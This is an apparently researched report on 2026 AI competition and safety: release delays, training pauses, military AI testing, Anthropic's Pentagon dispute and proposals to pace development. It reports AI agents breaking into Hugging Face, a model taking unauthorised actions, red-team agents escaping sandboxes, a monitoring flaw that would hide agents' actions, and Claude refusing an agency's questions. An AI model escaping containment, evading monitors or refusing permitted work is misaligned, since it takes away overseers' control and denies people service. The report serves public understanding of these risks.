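### Models held back from release

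The older policy had some effect. In February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the testers offered to stay up all night and finish testing in 72 hours, but Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, they decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

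Amodei called even this short delay "painful" because of the competition. He evidently felt the pressure that insiders describe, and he resisted it. Whether a testing period is long enough depends on the work involved: almost a week looks careful for answering one extra question about biological weapons, but less than a week looks hasty for the safety checks on o3.

Anthropic held back a model for much longer in 2026, keeping Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security holes, from general release between February and June. The Next Web points out that in the same half-year the company weakened its safety pledge, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model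 lead" by waiting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was practically level with OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index in June, which fits his account.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

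OpenAI gave up a planned product while it was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, which is probably the best single case against the claim that competitive pressure always prevails. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and still had a new flagship to sell.

### Pauses in training

A company that delays a release loses sales but can keep improving the model in private. Pausing training slows the race more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training four times between them in the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

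| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare models for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run, on hold separately, restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Staff returned to their usual work after meeting security criteria |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
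| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for the next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments continued |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework, for cyberattacks. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) aimed at deployment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Many other projects involving Astra or cyberattacks had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

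Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not go on with such work for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with stronger safeguards.

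At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause in some AI training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents the company had reported in late July, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and researchers who normally train new models worked on safeguards instead. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

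OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes (closed systems meant to contain them), moved between machines and reached the live internet. But they found no easy route out that would also have hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

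OpenAI repaired the flaws and moved this training into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that assess AI systems for danger, published a review from earlier in the year in which they had found several new weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause led to real improvements, but OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough.

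### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not going well enough by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

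Smaller research projects are going ahead, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use it for research into more capable models, though it may use it for safety and security work.

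Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. These are fair complaints about how well outsiders can check the announcement, but they do not show that it is untrue.

In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) describes this as a pause that was already over. Tech Trenches thinks it was a single delay, announced twice, which seems more likely because the training was not due to begin until November. The prospectus does make it harder to dismiss the delay as invented, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading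 investors.

### What the pauses cost

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much progress by stopping all work for six weeks as it would have lost by stopping for 12 weeks in 2025. It has not stopped all work, so the actual loss is smaller, but outsiders cannot tell how much smaller.

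A permanent precaution may delay a company more than a pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If that applied to the whole of a ten-week training run and OpenAI added no chips, the run would take 12 weeks. The extra two weeks would be longer than the September pause and would recur with every such run.

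It is hard to find a rival that clearly gained. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, but it must have been preparing that model for months. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, when its own summer pause took place, though Mowshowitz attributes this largely to the quality of the two companies' models. The summer pauses also probably overlapped. A company loses less by pausing when its closest competitor has paused too, so these pauses are weaker evidence of a willingness to fall behind than a pause by only one company would be.

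Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence of what investors think of pauses, because the prospectus had already mentioned the delay and funds that follow MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic could afford a pause, since by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public.

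Mowshowitz had also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. TechCentral.ie noted that the company warned in the prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than less cautious competitors' models. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway, though perhaps by too little to endanger its position.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions other possible motives, such as limiting spending, coping with a shortage of computing power or shutting out competitors. It also allows that companies may simply be frightened by what they see. A company that had run out of chips could call the wait a safety measure. However, moving 150 engineers off product work would be an odd way to hide a chip shortage, which makes the safety explanation more believable for Anthropic's summer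 pause.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and to use "market-like forces" to spread them. He stresses that this race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few people have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has seen the same happen, less often, with customers and the press.

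The mechanism is plausible because companies compete so hard for good researchers. A company that is careful alone may regain in talent what it loses in speed, which would make it less exposed in the sense that Askell and colleagues used in 2019. But Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, so nobody can check how often the mechanism has worked. It should also work only for practices that candidates know and care about. A researcher is more likely to choose an employer for its published safety research than for how it configures a test server.

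Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates cite X to fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much X matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" even if everyone copies them, and that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too.

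Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that Anthropic has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. He adds in a note that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. That weakens the case for taking the lead, because Anthropic would have little safety reason to push the frontier forward if it could get most of the benefit from second place.

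### Which practices spread

Written safety frameworks have spread further among AI companies than other safety measures. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments deserve some of the credit, because at an international summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and care. The new structure echoes Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The change may be an example of the race to the top, though OpenAI had published a Model Spec since 2024 and had its own reasons to revise it after the Hugging Face incident. The clearest recent case of one developer following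 another is Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both just learned that their models had broken into other people's computers, which is enough to explain why both paused. The companies probably did not copy each other. OpenAI announced its August pause first, but Anthropic's had lasted several weeks by the end of that month, so it had probably begun before the announcement.

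Meanwhile, some commitments became weaker. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and both companies at some point adopted exceptions that apply when rivals are careless. In late July 2026, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks from its strongest models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). Other teams took over its work, and OpenAI still bases its approach on the Preparedness Framework, but no single team is now responsible for the worst cases. OpenAI was about to declare its first model Critical when it made this change.

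Companies seem most willing to copy practices that require little sacrifice and that outsiders can see, such as publishing a framework. They have been much more reluctant to keep promises that might force them to fall behind. The pauses of 2026 are the main exception, though the company could end each one whenever it chose.

### Pressure, error or a change of mind

Some of what went wrong in 2026 looks like ordinary error. Four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems because a testing partner had left internet access on, despite instructions to switch it off. Hindustan Times reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Competition would be partly to blame if people were in too much of a hurry to check the settings or watch the sessions. A dated list of such mistakes would help to show whether this was the case, since mistakes caused by haste should be more common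 in the weeks before launches.

The same approach would work for shortened tests. For every model, a company could publish when the final version was ready, how many days each group of testers had, and when the model was released. Competition would be the likely cause if testing grew shorter whenever a rival was about to launch, while OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible if testing time fell steadily as automated tests improved, regardless of what rivals were doing. An outside group could also spend six months testing a model that OpenAI had tested for a week, and count the dangers OpenAI had missed.

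A company that has really changed its mind about a risk should have a new argument about that risk, and its new position should not depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also moved persuasion, such as the use of AI in political campaigns, from its list of severe risks to its other rules. OpenAI made this change while setting new criteria for the list, and the change did not depend on rivals, so it might well reflect a change of opinion. Anthropic's new policy is different because what the company must do depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

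Messages written before a decision would be the best evidence, since people who explain a decision afterwards tend to choose the most flattering reason. Evaluators with employee-level access might eventually see such messages. Until then, outsiders can ask whether companies are careful only when caution won't put them behind rivals. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months when it thought it was several months ahead, as one would expect if competition limits how long a company will delay. It announced the November delay without claiming such a lead, which is evidence against that explanation. January 2027 may provide a harder test, if a rival has released a better model by then and Anthropic's safety work is still unfinished.

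## What haste does to the safety of military AI

An AI company that releases a flawed model usually hears about it from customers within weeks, but an army may not discover a flaw in its weapons until it is at war. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the main danger of military competition in AI is that countries will rush unsafe systems into service for fear of falling behind.

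His argument builds on the security dilemma, since a military that assumes the worst about its rival will want to move faster. It will be tempted to save time on testing because skipping a test does no immediate visible harm. Skipping tests is riskier with AI than with a tank because a system that has learned from examples can do very well in familiar conditions but fail suddenly in new ones, which an enemy will try to create. Both countries can end up with weapons they cannot rely on, and having them first then makes little difference.

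None of this requires AGI. Ordinary targeting software would be enough, so Scharre's danger is closer than the one that frightens Hubinger or Coxon.

### Too little testing

Showing that a weapon rarely fails takes many tests. Suppose an army will accept one serious mistake in every 100 uses. To be 95 per cent confident that a system meets that standard, the army needs 299 realistic trials in a row without a serious mistake. After 30 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent. A new version of the software may behave differently, which makes the old trials less informative. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asked for new commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to repeat the trials.

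The trials also have to resemble war. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced the failure to a tiny rounding error in the system's clock that grew the longer the battery ran. After about 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second, and the radar was searching more than half a kilometre from the Scud's actual position.

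The Army had not expected crews to run a Patriot for so long without a restart, which would have reset the clock. Israeli users had noticed the problem two weeks before the attack, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after it. A long enough test would probably have exposed the error. The Patriot was not AI and no race caused the error, but an AI system can fail in many more ways that nobody thought to test for.

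### Operators who trust the machine too much

People check a machine less carefully once they have seen it be right many times. Haste makes this worse if the army trains operators to use a system quickly but has not had time to learn, or teach them, when the system fails.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The system had misclassified the plane as a missile aimed at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It thought the Patriot would probably have corrected the error if the crew had waited. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot.

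John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, counted 11 Patriot engagements in that war, two of them against friendly aircraft. He wrote that before the war, testers had seen the system misclassify aircraft.

Haste had a small part in the Tornado's loss. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less than they should have about which aircraft were nearby. The crew formally decided to fire, which shows that keeping a person in control can mean little if that person has been taught to accept the machine's output.

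### Too little time to decide

A ship's crew under missile attack may have no time for a careful decision and have to let a computer fire. Commanders can also create the shortage of time themselves. If they use software that proposes ten times as many targets but don't add reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described an extreme case, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. A sample check had suggested that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 mistakes on a list of that length. Officers also described constant pressure to produce more targets.

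The Israeli military denied that a machine chose targets and described Lavender as a database that analysts cross-checked with other intelligence. The figures therefore depend on anonymous testimony. If the figures are right, the reviewers could not have caught most errors in 20 seconds, and nothing about the people on the list required them to work that fast.

Competition could spread this practice. A commander who reviews each strike for 10 minutes may feel slow next to an enemy who takes 20 seconds, even if many of the enemy's strikes hit the wrong people.

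### Machines that react to each other

Two systems can each behave as their designers intended and still produce a disaster together. The best-documented example comes from financial markets, where exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Regulators found that in 14 seconds high-speed trading programs traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling eased after the exchange automatically halted trading in those contracts for five seconds.

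Scharre warns of a "flash war" that starts in the same way. One country's drones might treat a manoeuvre as an attack and respond, and the other country's drones might retaliate before either government knew what was happening. The two countries would have trained their systems in secret, so nobody could have tested them against each other. Nobody would have the power to pause both sides either, as an exchange can pause trading for five seconds.

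No such war has happened, and traders, unlike armies, act thousands of times a second. The RAND war game described earlier, in which an American and Japanese system unexpectedly counterattacked, is a closer comparison, but it was only a game. Escalation has the least military evidence behind it of the four dangers, though it could do the most damage.

### The case for moving quickly

Armies have their own reasons to want weapons that work. A faulty weapon can kill the soldiers who use it and lead to defeat in battle, and troops tend not to use equipment they distrust. Commanders face these problems whatever their rivals do, so military competition need not lower safety as much as Scharre fears.

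This reply works best for common faults that hurt the army's own side, because soldiers will notice them in exercises. It works less well for rare faults, harm to foreign civilians and escalation. The people who buy a system also often don't use it themselves. Hegseth wants projects ranked by speed and impact, so an official can get credit for an early delivery long before anyone finds out whether the system is reliable.

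Delays in supplying equipment also kill people. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to survive roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until 2007. Drones now create similar urgency. They cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it".

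Hegseth's recent order on counter-drone weapons turns this complaint into rules. According to the department's summary, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, explain any refusal in writing and usually finish legal reviews within ten days. If they do not act within 30 days, the request goes to Hegseth's office. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless something important has changed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had reissued the order in a corrected version by 10 November.

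Most of this is sensible for a jammer or a gun that stays the same from one base to the next. The order is not specifically about AI, and its text rules out compromises on safety. The rule against repeated reviews would be harder to apply to an AI model, because a small update can change the model's behaviour in ways its developer does not expect.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services run most tests. The office checks their test plans, writes its own assessments, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

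On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said that the office's redundant work was hampering the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. He ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days.

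Published figures for the size of the cut differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff beforehand, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the later audit found 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. On the audit's figures, the office lost 76 per cent of its authorised civilian posts, or 72 per cent of its civilian staff.

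The audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list. Remaining staff told the auditors they had been given more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because a contractor had managed it.

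The list itself has become shorter. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), says it fell from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense reports that 173 were on the list in May 2025 and that 90 were then removed. The letter's version seems more likely, since taking 90 from 265 leaves 175, which is close to 173. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so not all of the reduction is a loss of oversight.

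AI projects are especially likely to use faster routes that let the services build prototypes and field them within a few years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 programmes on the main fast route were on the office's list in February 2026. The office's staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

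In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), a former senior defence official disagreed with the critics. The official thought the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, since the services still do the testing, and would have worried more about lower testing standards. The audit summary lists no weapon that hurt anyone because of the cuts. But the office will find fewer problems with a quarter of its posts, and outsiders may not hear about those it does find. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

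Hegseth's order is good evidence that he wanted speed. It does not mention China or AI, so it is weaker evidence that an AI race led to the cuts.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One of its aims is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

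The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for realistic testing, but it does not ban any weapon. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, and a government that believes it is in a race may consider many needs urgent.

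On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still the policy.

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives reasons for both haste and caution. It criticises rivals for using AI with little regard for human oversight, and calls for the newest models to reach the military "without delay". It also says military AI must be reliable and controllable, and calls for standard testing methods and a test range. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That could include tools that only recommend targets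 to a person, and the Patriot and Lavender cases suggest a careful policy should cover them.

Since 8 September, the Pentagon has also required its programmers to get human approval for any AI-written change to code that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can act as a check by refusing to sell its AI for uses it considers unsafe. Anthropic tried this in February 2026, when Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved.

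He objected to the surveillance on principle, but his objection to the weapons was mostly about reliability. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help improve them.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that was true, the two sides were arguing more about who should decide how the military used Claude than about the uses themselves.

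Anthropic refused. Trump said the government would stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced their deal within hours. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts, and that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

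Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | Defence procurement law | Federal supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Ruling** | Against the Pentagon, August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| **Must the supplier mean harm?** | Yes | No |

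The California judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no hostile intent but upheld the second designation. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate in combat (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

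Both sides therefore worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that it would stop working when soldiers needed it. The Pentagon's fear is reasonable in principle, but its evidence was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery.

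On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, and the second designation still stands.

On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (reprinted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. In February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had listed only two exceptions to the military's use of Claude, and said the military was already using it to plan operations. Michael may have meant the terms for contractors rather than those in the Pentagon's own contract, but he did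 not say so.

### Did competition weaken the limits?

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols. It also says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It relies partly on technical controls to enforce them. Its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices in the field, and it runs and updates its own software to detect forbidden uses.

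OpenAI claims these safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were. They could be, since software that blocks a use may work better than a contract clause that forbids it. But keeping a model off a drone does not stop an officer from approving whatever targets the model recommends while running in a data centre. Trump's June memorandum may also limit OpenAI's control, because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or substantially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a developer with safety concerns about how a model is used could not withdraw it.

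Competition made Anthropic's refusal less effective because the Pentagon could announce a replacement the same day. It could not have done so if every frontier developer had insisted on the same terms. The day before the deadline, more than 100 Google employees had asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, so it may have hoped to stop the government from playing suppliers off against each other.

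But Anthropic did not weaken its limits, and the main pressure on it came from the Pentagon rather than from competitors. The Pentagon threatened to seize control of the technology under a law meant for emergencies, then gave Anthropic a label it had never before given an American company. The military also did not fully replace Claude, which it went on using in the Iran war.

Seventeen former national security officials expect the ruling to discourage other developers from setting limits. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they write that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The developers' next military contracts will be a better test of this prediction than OpenAI's contract, which came before any court had ruled.

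Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could bear the loss because most of its customers have no ties to the military. A contractor that sells mainly to the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse.

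## How insiders propose to slow the race

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI was ready to replace it the same day. A company that slows down alone similarly risks losing customers and investors to a rival. Most plans that insiders proposed later in 2026 would therefore slow several companies at once. Whether such a plan works depends on how much a company could gain by ignoring it and how soon anyone would notice.

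### What the extra time would be for

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI developer to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed it and no company paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because researchers could not have done much with the time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or hacking, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

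Today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. Amodei believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage.

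Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

Amodei's argument about 2023 can also be used against him. If the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about today's, then today's may also be too weak for them to learn much about superintelligence. He could reply that current models already deceive and cheat, so researchers have real examples to work on. That makes a slowdown more useful now than it would have been in 2023, but nobody knows whether a year or two would be enough.

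### Amodei's three steps

Amodei first wants every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working alongside staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work. Evaluators do not themselves slow development, but they make it harder for companies to cheat on an agreement to slow down.

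The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI. In one example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could improve or release it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

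Finally, Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

The steps need not come in this order, but the second has limited effect without the third. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals. An extra year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down. He therefore combines pacing with export controls, which he hopes will keep China further behind.

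### A legal speed limit

Amodei has long called for AI regulation, and on 30 November he outlined what a law should contain. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) set out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers.

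| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier developer to admit them |
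| Speed limit | Make a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to develop the next one |
| Pacing | Let regulators stop models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, could otherwise go through many generations before anyone had studied the first. A 90-day wait would limit this process to about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26.

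The speed limit would therefore slow companies fairly little while a new generation takes months to build, which should make it easier to accept now. It would slow them a lot if AI could design a successor in a week. A company could weaken the limit by improving its models in many small steps, each too small to count as "much more capable". Safety research is exempt from the wait, so someone would also have to decide what counts as safety research.

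A law of this kind would change the incentives for American companies more than anything else insiders have proposed, because regulators could bar a company that rushed ahead from using or selling what it had built. Its effect would depend heavily on the thresholds, which Amodei leaves to a qualified agency, such as CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. He suggests no figures.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but objects to Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risks very small, and says Amodei gives little argument for it. If Mowshowitz is right, a company could pass every audit and still build something nobody can control.

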